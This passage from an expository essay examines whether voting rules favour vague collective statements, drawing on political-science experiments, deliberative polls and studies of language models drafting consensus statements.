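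The precise statement "Charge cars £5.20" also beats this range, by 5 to 4, with the votes of those who want £5 or £10. Jensen's calculations for a large electorate with squared losses suggest that no range can beat every precise rival unless voters who like the vague candidate put a weight of more than about 43 per cent on the most favourable outcome.

Voters can also prefer a vague statement because of how it compares with a rival. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, assume that voters judge each possible outcome partly by comparing it with the other candidate's position, and that differences matter more close to a voter's ideal. Suppose a resident who wants no charge compares "Manage traffic fairly" with "Charge cars £5". In one formula Callander and Wilson suggest, the vague statement gains half a point if it leads to no charge and loses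 only a sixth of a point if it leads to £10. If voters give such comparisons enough weight, they can prefer vagueness even with squared losses. Callander and Wilson find that candidates then compete by being vague, and that voters end up worse off than if candidates had to be precise.

A statement may also gain support because voters disagree about what it means. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) shows that a politician can beat a policy at the median by telling different voters about different ranges of outcomes, without lying to any of them. It recommends publicising all the advertisements to remove this advantage. Residents who rank drafts all see the same words, but this won't help much if one side reads "fairly" as "without charging anyone" and the other as "by making drivers pay".

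### Does everyone accept a weaker statement?

Another argument for the success of vague statements relies on logical implication. "Charge cars £5" implies "Charge cars", because nobody can do the first without doing the second. Anyone who accepts the £5 charge should therefore accept "Charge cars", and some people who reject £5 may accept it too. If people reason this way, weakening a statement can never reduce the number who accept it. At the extreme, "The town should adopt the right traffic policy" rules out nothing, so everybody should accept it.

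According to the scoring rubric in *Agora*, complex proposals with clear stances may have low support. Low and colleagues argue much the same about detail. A statement that names an actor, a mechanism or a deadline takes a position that some agents won't endorse.

*Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* (2011) uses a more general principle, that a conclusion deserves at least as much belief as the weakest of its premises. This agrees with counting supporters when there is one premise, but may not when there are several. If six of nine residents want to charge cars and six want to spend more on buses, the principle gives doing both a support of at least six, though as few as three residents may want both.

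The Schulze rule is among the rules that follow from this principle. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C, and the support for that conclusion is at least the smaller of the two supports. The rule therefore measures a chain of wins by its weakest link. But it applies this logic only to claims about which statement is better, and takes no account of whether one statement implies another.

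### Accepting a statement and preferring it

We can infer little about residents' rankings from which statements they accept, because a resident may accept two statements and still prefer the stronger one. A different group of nine, for example, might choose among four statements, each of which implies the next.

| Statement | Residents who accept it |
|---|---|
| Charge cars £5 and spend the money on buses | 3 |
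| Charge cars £5 | 5 |
| Charge cars | 7 |
| Do something about traffic | 9 |

Under approval voting, each person marks every option she accepts, and the option with the most marks wins. "Do something about traffic" would win with nine marks.

Now suppose each resident's first choice is the strongest statement she accepts, followed by weaker ones in order of strength. She ranks the statements she rejects below those, with the strongest last. These preferences are single-peaked on a scale of commitment, so Black's theorem applies to that scale instead of the scale of charges. The median resident's favourite is "Charge cars £5", which beats the statement about buses by 6 to 3 and both weaker statements by 5 to 4. In general, the Condorcet winner in such a group is the strongest statement that a majority accepts.

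Borda elects "Charge cars" with 17 points, ahead of "Charge cars £5" with 16. That statement is less committal than the one the Condorcet rules choose here, but more committal than the one approval voting chooses.

Because the winner commits to something definite, four of the nine residents reject it, which is the kind of result that Chooi and colleagues object to. If no definite statement is acceptable to a majority, the same reasoning leads to a vague winner. The result also depends on people who accept both texts preferring the stronger one, but some might choose the weaker text so that the whole group can sign it.

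Tests by Low and colleagues show that two language models can differ widely when making such comparisons. The researchers asked a model to write a specific statement for each of ten deliberations, and a general one as a baseline. Two other models, rather than residents, then judged which text better represented each participant. The researchers counted only judgements that stayed the same when they reversed the order of the texts. Comparing the same statements for the same participants, one judge chose the specific statement 26 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent.

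### Objections to what a statement leaves out

Even the claim about acceptance can fail, because people object to omissions. A carer might accept "Charge cars £5 and exempt carers" but reject "Charge cars £5", since without the exemption she would expect to pay. Her position is reasonable, because she reads the shorter text as a proposal to charge everyone, which the longer text doesn't imply.

Experiments on language show that people sometimes reject a weak statement even when they know a stronger one is true. *Some Pieces Are Missing* describes a study in which the psychologist Ira Noveck asked people to judge sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks". All giraffes have long necks, so the sentence is true, but only 41 per cent of adults accepted it. Children aged 8 to 10 accepted such sentences 89 per cent of the time.

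The usual explanation, given in *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations*, is that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to make the strongest statement her knowledge allows. If she says "some", they infer that "all" is false. A council that receives "Manage traffic fairly" might similarly infer that the residents don't want a charge, or that they couldn't agree on one. A resident who wants a £10 charge could therefore refuse to sign the vague statement, even though her own view implies it.

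She might also sign it and still rank it low. In *Pragmatic tolerance*, Katsos and Bishop (2011) studied how adults and children aged 5 and 6 judge true statements that leave something out. In one story, a mouse picks up all of the carrots, and Mr Caveman reports that it picked up some of them. His report is true but incomplete, so there may be no single correct response when people can only answer "right" or "wrong". Katsos and Bishop therefore also let people reward the answer with a small, big or huge strawberry. They concluded that both age groups notice the missing information but don't penalise it as strictly as a falsehood. A voter can't express that middle judgement on an approval ballot, but in a ranking she can place an incomplete statement below a fuller one and above one she thinks is wrong.

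## Do people have a preferred level of commitment, and is it vagueness?

A resident may find "Manage traffic fairly" too vague to be worth sending and a page of hours and exemptions too detailed to sign, so her preferred level of commitment is somewhere in between. If the group's preferences are single-peaked on commitment, Black's theorem implies that the Condorcet winner has the median resident's preferred level of commitment and is therefore vague only if that resident prefers vagueness.

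### A model of the best width

In a simple, purely illustrative model, five committee members want charges of £1, £3, £5, £6 and £9. The candidate statements are all ranges centred on £5 and differ only in width. Each member optimistically assumes that the council will choose whichever charge in the range is closest to the one she wants, but she also dislikes empty statements.

Let d be the distance between £5 and the charge a member wants, and w the half-width of the range. Her loss is max(0, d − w) + kw, where k, between 0 and 1, is the penalty for emptiness per £1 of half-width. If the range stops short of the charge she wants, adding £1 to the half-width brings it £1 closer and adds only k in penalty. Once the range includes that charge, widening it further only increases her loss. Her favourite half-width is therefore w = d, which gives the narrowest range that includes the charge she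 wants.

The table shows each member's loss when k is 0.4.

| Member wants | £5 exactly | £4 to £6 | £3 to £7 | £2 to £8 | £1 to £9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| £6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| £3 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| £1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| £9 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Borda points | 6 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The range from £3 to £7 is the Condorcet winner, beating the exact charge by 4 to 1 and each of the other ranges by 3 to 2. Borda also elects it. It is the narrowest of these ranges to include the charges that most members want. If members instead approved every range that included the charge they wanted, the widest range would win with five approvals, and £3 to £7 would get only three.

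The Condorcet result is the same for any k between 0 and 1, because k doesn't change anybody's favourite width. But k can change the Borda result. If k is 0.8, the ranges £4 to £6 and £3 to £7 tie with 12 points each.

The widest statement wins in this model if most members are far from the centre, or if members don't mind vagueness and so have no objection to widening a range. In the first traffic vote, eight of the nine residents wanted a charge £5 away from the centre, so their favourite half-width would be £5, and "Manage traffic fairly" would win. A closely divided group of hopeful readers could therefore choose a vague statement even if all of them disliked vagueness somewhat.

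All of this depends on readers being hopeful. Suppose a member expects a charge that is only a share h of the way from the centre to the point in the range she likes best. As long as the range stops short of the charge she wants, her loss is d − hw + kw, so widening the range helps her only if h is greater than k. If h is smaller, her favourite statement is the exact £5 charge, however far it is from what she wants. Experiments can give some indication of whether hope (h) outweighs the dislike of emptiness (k).

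The model also assumes that every range has the same centre, which wouldn't be true of a real list of drafts. Suppose the committee can choose from £5 exactly, £3 to £7, and £5 to £7, with fully hopeful readers and k again at 0.4. The range from £3 to £7 beats the exact charge by 4 to 1. It loses by 3 to 2 to the range from £5 to £7, which is less empty and still suits the members who want £5, £6 and £9. But the exact charge beats the range from £5 to £7, also by 3 to 2. The result is a majority cycle, even though everyone's preferences are single-peaked when the centre stays the same.

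### Do voters avoid vague candidates?

The best evidence on how people react to vagueness comes from experiments about politicians. In August 2007, Tomz and Van Houweling asked 1,001 American adults how far the government should increase or cut its services, on a seven-point scale. Respondents then chose between pairs of invented candidates. One candidate in each pair took an exact position, while the other's position covered three neighbouring points. For example, the vague candidate might want to increase services without saying by how much. Half the respondents saw candidates identified only by letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

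Tiemann repeated the main comparisons in February 2021 with 1,593 German voters. The parties had no real names, and their positions were on an 11-point scale from left to right. The vague party again covered three points.

The table gives the share of respondents who chose the vague option in three situations.

| Situation | US, no party labels | US, party labels | Germany, no party labels |
|---|---|---|---|
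| Both options have the same centre | 32% | 50% | 51% |
| Both are centred on the voter's own position | 25% | 40% | 49% |
| The voter is midway between the two centres | 64% | 62% | 50% |

The case where both options have the same centre is closest to the model, because only their width differs. If most people were hopeful readers with little dislike of emptiness, voters away from the centre would have preferred the vague option. But only 34 per cent of them did in the American experiment without party labels, and the German voters were almost evenly split. Neither result suggests that most people are drawn to vagueness for its own sake, and only the American one suggests that they avoid it.

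A voter whose position is at the shared centre has nothing to gain from vagueness, but a quarter of the Americans in this situation chose the vague candidate when there were no party labels. Tomz and Van Houweling had found an error rate of 15.5 per cent in earlier work, so mistakes probably explain only some of these choices. They suggest that some voters see a vague candidate as more flexible.

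It is harder to explain why 64 per cent of Americans chose the vague candidate when they were midway between the two centres. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that the figure may have been low when the centres were the same because respondents had nothing else to distinguish the candidates, and so took the description of one as vague to be an implied criticism. If that is right, people choosing between two drafts that differ only in how detailed they are may judge the vaguer one more harshly than they would if the drafts also took different positions.

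### How hopeful are readers?

Tomz and Van Houweling also measured hope directly. They showed each respondent a vague candidate, asked which of the three positions in the range the candidate would actually take, and compared the answer with the middle of the range. A fully hopeful respondent whose own view was outside the range would have placed the candidate one step closer to herself than the middle.

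Respondents showed hardly any hope about candidates without party labels. On average, independents placed these candidates 0.01 steps closer to themselves than the middle of the range, and party supporters placed them 0.06 steps further away. Neither figure differed reliably from zero. Respondents were hopeful only about candidates from their own party, whom they placed 0.32 steps closer. They placed the other party's candidates 0.11 steps further away, a difference that could be due to chance.

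In the model, these results suggest that h is close to zero for a text that nobody associates with a friend or ally, so even a slight dislike of emptiness would make the exact statement everyone's favourite. For a text from a trusted source, h might be about a third, and vagueness would attract only readers whose dislike of emptiness was less than a third.

People also differ in how much vagueness they tolerate. Among Americans who saw no party labels, those who said they preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate. Those who were extremely sure of their own position were also about 9 points less likely, though this estimate is less certain. When the candidates had party labels, both effects shrank to about 5 points and could have been due to chance. This suggests that a group whose members haven't made up their minds might accept a vaguer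 statement than a group with firm views.

Most people, however, seem to care much more about position than about precision. Tiemann compared the choices of 793 voters who saw the same two positions twice, first with both parties precise and then with one of them vague. More than 84 per cent made the same choice both times. About 8 per cent switched to the party that had become vague, and 7 per cent switched away from it. In the American experiment without party labels, 39 of the 207 respondents who had rejected the precise version of a candidate chose the vague one, and 35 of the 275 who had chosen the precise version rejected the vague one.

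### Ranges and evasions

In most of these comparisons, a bar on a diagram showed the vague option's range. A reader of "Manage traffic fairly" has no such diagram. Tiemann therefore also described the parties in words to four groups of about 400 voters. One group compared two precise parties, one on each side of the centre. In the other three groups, one of the two parties was less clear.

One description placed the less clear party's policies somewhere among three neighbouring points on the scale. The party won 40.2 per cent of the choices. Tiemann counts this as no penalty, because the centre-right party won 39.5 per cent when both parties were precise. But according to the article, the precise party was randomly assigned to the left or the right. If so, the correct comparison is 50 per cent, and the verbal description lowered the party's share by about ten points. The wording could have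 contributed, since it openly mentioned "some amount of unclarity".

Another party was described as having avoided positions on the main issues of the campaign, and only 25.1 per cent chose it. A party whose rival camps had agreed a truce, leaving its future direction open, did almost as badly. Tiemann estimates that a party with this kind of uncertainty would need to offer voters an advantage worth about two points on the 11-point scale to win half the votes.

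This penalty was about the same for voters near the party and voters far from it. Tiemann infers that they were judging the party's character or competence, and were less worried about which policy they would get. In the model, the penalty for emptiness is also the same for every voter. But the descriptions attributed the uncertainty to evasion or infighting, and the experiment can't separate dislike of those causes from dislike of vagueness itself.

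Politicians seem to avoid complete vagueness. Tomz and Van Houweling examined 429 statements about the level of taxes from debates in the 2008 American presidential campaign. About 48 per cent were specific, 41 per cent gave a direction without an amount, and only 1 per cent left every direction open. They suggest that voters may accept moderate vagueness but reject candidates who are totally vague, which would put voters' preferred level of commitment between the two extremes. They did not test this, and candidates may have other reasons to say which way taxes should go.

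They also found a few statements that promised only a goal, such as a "fairer" tax system. These are the most similar to "Manage traffic fairly", but they made up 2 per cent of the tax proposals, and Tomz and Van Houweling warn that voters may react to them differently.

### Broad appeals and vague promises

Vagueness does somewhat better in research on real parties. According to Tiemann, large centrist parties used to benefit from blurring their positions to appeal to many groups at once, while studies by Lehrer and Lin link internal division to losses. A broad appeal may therefore work only for a party that looks united. Tiemann also describes an experiment by Nasr in which 22,000 people in fourteen European countries read parties' own statements about European integration. The effect of an unclear statement depended on how it was unclear and on what the competing parties offered.

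Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* reports a survey experiment on a real politician's unclear position, Kamala Harris's stance on healthcare during the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents. It also made respondents view her less favourably relative to Donald Trump. The respondents already knew something about the candidates, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less room for the wording to change their views.

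Vagueness may help a politician more after an election than before it. Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson argue in *Campaign promises political ambiguity and globalization* that a vague statement is compatible with many later policies, so voters are less likely to see any of them as a broken promise. They combine a survey experiment with a study of 293 election platforms from 44 parties in six countries between 1970 and 2019.

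In a 2024 online experiment, 4,277 American adults read a statement about corporate taxes by an invented politician from the party they preferred. In the clear version, he took the respondent's side on tax breaks for large companies. In the vague version, he promised only tax policies that would help the economy and create jobs. Respondents then learned how he had voted on a bill about those tax breaks and rated him from 0 to 10.

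If he voted the way voters wanted, they rated him practically the same after a clear statement as after a vague one, about 6.75 on average. If he voted against their wishes, they rated him 4.4 after a clear promise and 4.9 after a vague one, so vagueness gave him some protection from disappointed voters.

A group's statement could work in a similar way. If the council later does something they dislike, residents who lost the argument over the charge may resent "Manage traffic fairly" less than a statement that specifies a £5 charge. But this experiment doesn't measure which text people would have chosen beforehand, because each respondent read only one version and rated the politician after learning the outcome. The clear version also always matched the respondent's own view, so the experiment can't show how a clear promise affects people who disagree with it.

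### When the alternatives change the preference

In the model, each reader has a fixed favourite width. But if voters judge a platform partly by comparing it with its rival, as Callander and Wilson assume, their taste for vagueness depends on the alternatives.

Suppose the choice is between "Charge cars £5" and a text that is equally likely to lead to £4 or £6. Under one of Callander and Wilson's formulas, a resident who wants £3 gives the uncertain text a bonus of about 0.03. The possible drop from £5 to £4 matters more to her than the possible rise to £6, because it is closer to what she wants. A resident who wants £5 gives the uncertain text a penalty of 0.5, since either outcome would be worse for her than £5. For a resident who wants no charge, the bonus is only about 0.005, because both texts are so far from what she wants that the difference between them matters little to her.

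Vagueness therefore appeals most to people at a moderate distance from the centre, on either side. Those at the centre prefer the exact text, and those furthest away may too, if they dislike risk. The members with the most distant views don't necessarily want the widest statement, unlike in the model of the best width.

If Callander and Wilson are right, adding or removing a draft could also change how someone compares two others. Her ranking would then depend on the list of drafts as well as on her views, so it would be misleading to speak of her preferred level of commitment. Even in this theory, competition doesn't make candidates completely vague. When each candidate may name two possible policies and comparisons carry moderate weight, each names the median voter's favourite and one further towards the candidate's own side.

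This is a formal theory, and the article contains no experiment with vague platforms. Callander and Wilson mention a companion paper in which they tested the theory, but only for precise platforms.

### Can discussion create a common scale?

Readers' preferences over commitment might also fail to be single-peaked because readers disagree about which drafts commit to more. One resident may consider the hours when a charge applies an important commitment, while another considers them a detail for the council. Discussion could help if it led readers to rank the drafts' levels of commitment in the same order.

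*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tests whether discussion has this effect on policy questions. It uses data from nine Deliberative Polls, events at which a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing material, talks in small groups and questions experts over a weekend. Participants ranked three to five options per issue, on thirteen issues in total, before the event and again at the end.

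List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked on the same ordering of the options. A share of 100 per cent would meet Black's condition. With strict rankings, the share can't fall below two-thirds for three options, one-third for four or about 13 per cent for five.

| Public attention to the issue before the event | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
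|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% |

Across all thirteen issues, the share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points. It rose by 13.4 points on the ten issues with low or moderate public attention, but didn't rise on the three prominent ones. List and colleagues had expected this difference, because people would already have discussed the prominent issues in everyday life. The high starting figure for those issues is less impressive because each had only three options.

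The share of participants with single-peaked preferences rose most, from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent, on whether the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their tax revenue. The options were easy to put in order, since they ranged from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to a state requirement. Half of the participants discussed this question first, and the other half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the increase came in the period when they discussed revenue sharing, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

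After discussion, participants did not generally agree more about what to do. First choices became more concentrated for only four of the thirteen issues, and on average they became slightly more scattered. So discussion can make a median easier to find without bringing people closer to it. List and colleagues think a winner at the median can be an attractive compromise, but critics of Condorcet rules worry about such winners.

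Learning also seems to matter. On the ten issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by 14.7 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5.2 points among those who knew less. On the three prominent issues, it fell by 10.6 points among the less informed participants. Members who skim a list of drafts may therefore get little of the benefit.

These polls concerned positions, so they can't show whether discussion also gives people a common view of commitment. Each New Haven option leaves the towns less freedom than the one before, but this isn't a scale of commitment, because "full local control" is as definite a policy as a state requirement. After the discussion, the Condorcet winner changed from state incentives to voluntary agreements, which are milder but no vaguer.

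### From politicians to texts

Some of these results should apply to statements better than others. The comparisons between options with the same centre resemble a choice between two drafts that propose about the same charge, one with an exact figure and one without. They suggest that the vaguer draft would have no general advantage and might have a disadvantage. The finding that hope depends on party loyalty should also be relevant, because residents may read a vague draft more generously if they trust its author or the council.

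The value of flexibility probably carries over less well from politicians to statements. A vague politician can respond to events after the election, but a vague statement leaves the group with no further say unless the council consults it again. The penalty for evasion may not carry over fully either. Voters who hear that a party dodged the main questions have someone to blame, but a resident reading an anonymous draft may not suspect anyone of dodging, or even notice what the draft leaves out.

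Choosing between two options also reveals less than ranking a whole list. In the American and German experiments, the vague option nearly always covered three points on the scale. A voter who chose the exact position over that range might have liked a two-point range best, and one who chose the range might have wanted a wider one. The results therefore show which of two levels of commitment people chose, but not which level they would have liked best.

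To measure preferences over commitment, researchers would have to write several statements that take the same position in different amounts of detail, and have the same people rank them all. They could then check whether the rankings were single-peaked and where the median peak was. None of these experiments did this. Low and colleagues compared specific and general texts, but their judges were language models, not people.

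## What happens when a language model writes the candidates?

The voting rule affects which proposals are worth making for candidates for office. It might affect a language model's drafts in the same way if the model is trained or instructed to produce winners. A draft, like a candidate, can attract votes by taking a popular position or by avoiding commitments.

### Downs's argument for the median

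The economist Anthony Downs argued that two parties competing for votes will both end up at the median. He adapted a 1929 model by Harold Hotelling, according to *Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, 2013). In Hotelling's model, firms choose sites along a main street and customers go to the nearest one.

Suppose the charges that residents want are spread evenly from £0 to £10, so the median is £5. If one candidate proposes £8, a rival can win by proposing £7, which is closer to £5. The first candidate can then move closer still. They stop only when both propose £5, because a candidate who moved away from £5 would certainly lose instead of having an even chance of winning. Economists call this an equilibrium, a set of positions from which nobody can gain by moving alone.

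The argument assumes that candidates care only about winning, know what voters want and can change position freely.

### Where several candidates can stand together

In 1987 the political scientist Gary Cox worked out when any number of candidates can all take the same position with none of them wanting to move. Cahan and colleagues restate his theorem for scoring rules, which give each candidate points based on their place in each voter's ranking.

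Suppose four candidates all propose £4, and voters rank them in random order. Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, so each candidate averages 1.5 points per voter. A candidate who raises her proposal very slightly comes first for the 60 per cent of voters who want more than £4, and last for the rest. Her average rises to 1.8 points, so £4 is not an equilibrium. If all four propose £5 instead, the same move puts her first for at most half the voters. Her average would then be at most 1.5 points, so she has no reason to move.

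In general, a small move to one side gains a candidate points if the share of voters on that side is greater than (a − l)/(f − l). Here f and l are the points for first and last place, and a is the average number of points over all places.

Black's theorem gives the answer for Condorcet rules, which aren't scoring rules. If all four candidates propose £4, one who switches to £5 beats each of the others with 55 per cent of the vote. If all four propose £5, any candidate who switches loses to each of the other three.

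| Rule | Share of voters needed on one side for a small move to pay | Where all four can stand together |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | 25% | Nowhere |
| Borda | 50% | Only at £5 |
| Condorcet rules | 50% | Only at £5 |
| Anti-plurality (fewest last places) | 75% | Anywhere from £2.50 to £7.50 |

Borda and the Condorcet rules therefore draw candidates to the same place, however many candidates there are. A group that wanted to avoid the convergence Downs described would gain nothing by switching from Schulze to Borda, but plurality does drive candidates apart. With four candidates, two could settle at £2.50 and two at £7.50. Each would get a quarter of the votes, and none could do better by moving.

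Borda and Condorcet rules may choose different winners when statements differ in several ways. In *Borda count in n dimensional issue space*, Feld and Grofman report that the two winners will then be distinct except in very implausible circumstances. They also show that the Borda result depends on which alternatives the count covers, and when a language model writes the candidates, its output determines those alternatives.

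If every candidate proposes a £5 charge, voters have to choose between them by whatever still differs, such as tone, exemptions or level of detail. Commitment therefore matters more when the candidates converge on a position. That could favour either the precise draft or the vague one, as the comparison of neutral, hopeful and fearful readers showed.

### Whom candidates have reason to please

*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023) simulates which voters a candidate should try to win over. Each simulated electorate has 72 voters and, in the main version, five candidates. Ogren sorts the voters from those most opposed to a candidate to those most in favour, and divides them into 24 groups of three. The simulation then slightly raises or lowers one group's opinion of the candidate and checks whether this changes the result. The more often it does, the more weight that group gets,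 and the average weight is 1.

Under MinMax, the Condorcet-consistent rule that Ogren used, the most strongly opposed voters have a weight of 0.64. Their weight is 0.31 under instant runoff and almost zero under plurality. Fewer than 2 per cent of the simulated elections had a majority cycle, so the Schulze rule and ranked pairs would give nearly the same figures as MinMax.

For example, one voter might rank the candidates A, B, C and another might rank them C, A, B, and B could persuade either of them to put B above A. Under plurality, B gains a vote only by persuading the first voter, since the second would still vote for C. Under a Condorcet rule, B gains one vote in the contest against A by persuading either voter.

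Ogren left Borda out because it behaves erratically when people vote strategically. If people vote honestly, though, B would gain one point and A would lose one no matter which voter changed her mind. In this example, B therefore has the same reason to try to win over an opponent under Borda as under a Condorcet rule.

This is the best support so far for the idea that Condorcet rules encourage inoffensive texts. Suppose a rewording slightly pleases the most opposed voters and slightly displeases the same number of voters of average weight. By Ogren's figures, the rewording would help the draft under a Condorcet rule only if the opponents gained more than about 1.6 times what the others lost. Under instant runoff, the threshold would be about 3.2 times the others' loss. So even under a Condorcet rule, the rewording would hurt the draft if the gains and losses were equal.

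With ten candidates, the incentives to appeal to different voters become more even under MinMax and more lopsided under instant runoff. A long list of drafts could therefore increase MinMax's reward for pleasing everyone. The rules differ less if voters consider who is likely to win, because a candidate's opponents then matter much more under plurality and instant runoff.

But the simulation changes voters' opinions directly, without specifying what edit to the draft would change them. A draft could win over an opponent by removing a number she dislikes, which makes it commit to less, or by adding an exemption she wants, which makes it commit to more.

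Ogren also describes a study by Robinette in which candidates do choose their positions. Robinette trained a neural network to predict a candidate's chance of winning from everyone's positions on a single scale. Candidates who used these predictions converged on the centre under Condorcet methods but avoided the exact centre under instant runoff.

### Picking the best of several drafts

The winning draft can be close to the median even if the language model has no strategy. Suppose it writes n drafts independently, and their distances from the median are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If voters judge drafts by distance alone, a Condorcet rule elects the draft nearest the median. The chance that all n drafts are further than d from the median is (1 − d)ⁿ. Integrating this over d from 0 to 1 gives the nearest draft's average distance, which is 1/(n + 1).

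| Number of drafts | Average distance of the nearest | The same distance if drafts range from £0 to £10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | £2.50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | £1.00 |
| 16 | 0.06 | £0.29 |

A voting rule can't choose a position that the model never drafts. If each draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between £7 and £9 while the median resident wants £5, the winner averages £7.40 with four drafts and £7.12 with sixteen. More drafts bring the winner closer to £7 but never below it.

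This calculation covers only position. If the generator's vague and precise drafts are spread along the scale in the same way, selecting for position doesn't change the share of winners that are vague. But if the generator tends to be vague in the middle, that share changes a lot.

Suppose the model writes vaguely only when a draft's position is within £1 of £5. Only a fifth of its drafts are vague, but the winner is vague whenever at least one draft falls in that band, which happens 59 per cent of the time with four drafts and 97 per cent with sixteen. The residents in this example don't care about vagueness either way, and the rule takes no account of it. Vague drafts win so often because the model is vague near the middle and the rule selects drafts from there. It is therefore crucial to know whether real models write this way.

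### Training on predicted agreement

A generator can also learn to write drafts that win, which is the closest equivalent to a candidate seeking votes. If its developers reward it for drafts that a group is likely to endorse, it will produce such drafts more often, whatever made them popular.

An early system shows how hard it can be to separate training from selection. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), British participants in groups of four or five wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model called Chinchilla wrote 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicted how much each participant would agree with each one. The system chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Unlike the later Habermas Machine, it used no voting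 rule.

Bakker and colleagues trained the generator on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, rather than directly on agreement, so that its drafts would keep taking a variety of stances. But the training probably still pushed the drafts somewhat towards agreement. In the second round of training, participants saw only statements that the predictor had already selected. Bakker and colleagues also note that participants may have given higher quality ratings to statements they agreed with.

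People agreed modestly more with the selected statements than with single drafts from the same generator. In the statistical model, selection had an effect of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for the earlier training on quality. People's ratings did not differ reliably between selection by the average prediction, by the prediction for the least satisfied member, and by a rule in between.

One test suggests that the statements were not completely generic. The researchers sometimes left out one or two participants' opinions without telling anyone. Those participants rated their agreement with the resulting statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. If the statements had been bland enough for anyone to accept, leaving out those opinions should have made little difference to agreement.

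A randomly chosen example, on speed limits, is similarly mixed. One participant wanted lower limits, another was broadly content with the current ones, and a third wanted to lower only some, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement, especially near schools, and more education about driving too fast. This statement gives a clear answer to the question, but no detail about who should enforce the limits or how.

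Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred their system's statements. The statements also received more top ratings for quality, so they may simply have been more sensible or better written. They were not scored for vagueness, which could have helped, hurt or made no difference.

Training a generator on average agreement may also steer its drafts away from the option a Condorcet rule would favour. In the committee whose median was £3 and mean £5, the mean has the highest average agreement if each member's disagreement grows with the square of the distance from their preferred charge. A generator trained on that average would learn to write drafts around £5, the midpoint between the camps. A Condorcet rule would then elect the lowest charge among those drafts, because it is closest to what the majority camp wants.

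### What the prompt asks for

The simplest way to get a language model to write compromises is to ask for them. In their study of common ground, Chooi and colleagues gave a model a fictional person's characteristics and asked it for a "bridging statement" that reflected the person's values but also sought common ground. In another prompt, they showed it existing statements and asked for a new one representing "a reasonable middle ground". When they gave the model only the topic, they also told it to "acknowledge different viewpoints". They warned against extreme or polarising framing only when asking it to select one of 100 finished statements.

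Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, gave almost the opposite instructions. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a short, strong opinion with "a single, clear stance". They told it not to list several viewpoints and required a "VERY HIGH" level of detail within a word limit.

The prompts differ because Chooi and colleagues wanted one statement for everybody, while Boehmer and colleagues wanted several, each written for people with similar opinions. A clear stance is easier to agree on in a like-minded group. To measure the effect of the wording alone, researchers would have to give both prompts to the same model with the same group's opinions.

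Explicitly asking for a clear stance doesn't always produce one. Boehmer and colleagues applied one version of their method to 80 reviews of a contraceptive pill, eight for each rating from 1 to 10. Of the five statements it produced, one calls the pill an absolute nightmare and another calls it absolutely worth sticking with, but two describe it as a mixed bag. This is likely because the method sets people aside once a statement represents them, so the remaining people may have less in common.

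The two "mixed bag" statements list migraines, mood swings, blood clots, clearer skin and lighter periods, but they recommend little beyond caution. Asking for detail therefore doesn't guarantee a definite recommendation. To get one on the traffic charge, the prompt would have to require the amount, the hours and who collects the money.

Prompts can also make the candidates more varied. Chooi and colleagues wrote each of their 100 statements from a different person's point of view, and found that this gave a more interesting range than their other methods. A wider range gives a voting rule more positions to choose from, though every writer in that experiment was still told to build bridges.

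### Where the comparison with candidates fails

A politician competes against rivals, but a generator usually writes all the candidate statements. It has no incentive to make one draft beat another unless its training rewards that, and it has no policy goal of its own. Downs's argument therefore doesn't apply just because a group votes on the drafts.

A generator can nevertheless have a default position. Chooi and colleagues tested this by asking a model for common-ground statements without telling it anything about the voters. They measured how far each statement was from the proportional veto core. A score of 0 means no coalition can block the statement, and a higher score means preventing a block would require ignoring more voters. The voters were fictional people whose rankings came from another model.

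| Topic | All voters | Progressive voters only | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.278 |
| Environment | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.084 |
| Healthcare | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

On abortion, the model's statements suited the mixed group and the progressives far better than the conservatives. For the conservatives, they did worse than a statement picked at random from the list, which scored 0.175. A statement too empty to suit anyone in particular should have done about equally well with both camps, so the model seems to have had a position on abortion, closer to the progressives' than to the conservatives'. It showed no such lean on healthcare. If a generator's drafts cluster around its own default position, a Condorcet rule can only choose the draft nearest to the group's median.

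A language model can also change a proposal's commitments more easily than a politician can. It can turn "Charge cars £5 on weekdays" into "Introduce a modest charge at busy times" in one revision, and it has no record for voters to compare with the new wording. In Tiemann's experiment, voters punished a party for avoiding the main issues. That check on vagueness is weaker for anonymous drafts, because a resident may not know that an earlier version was more specific.

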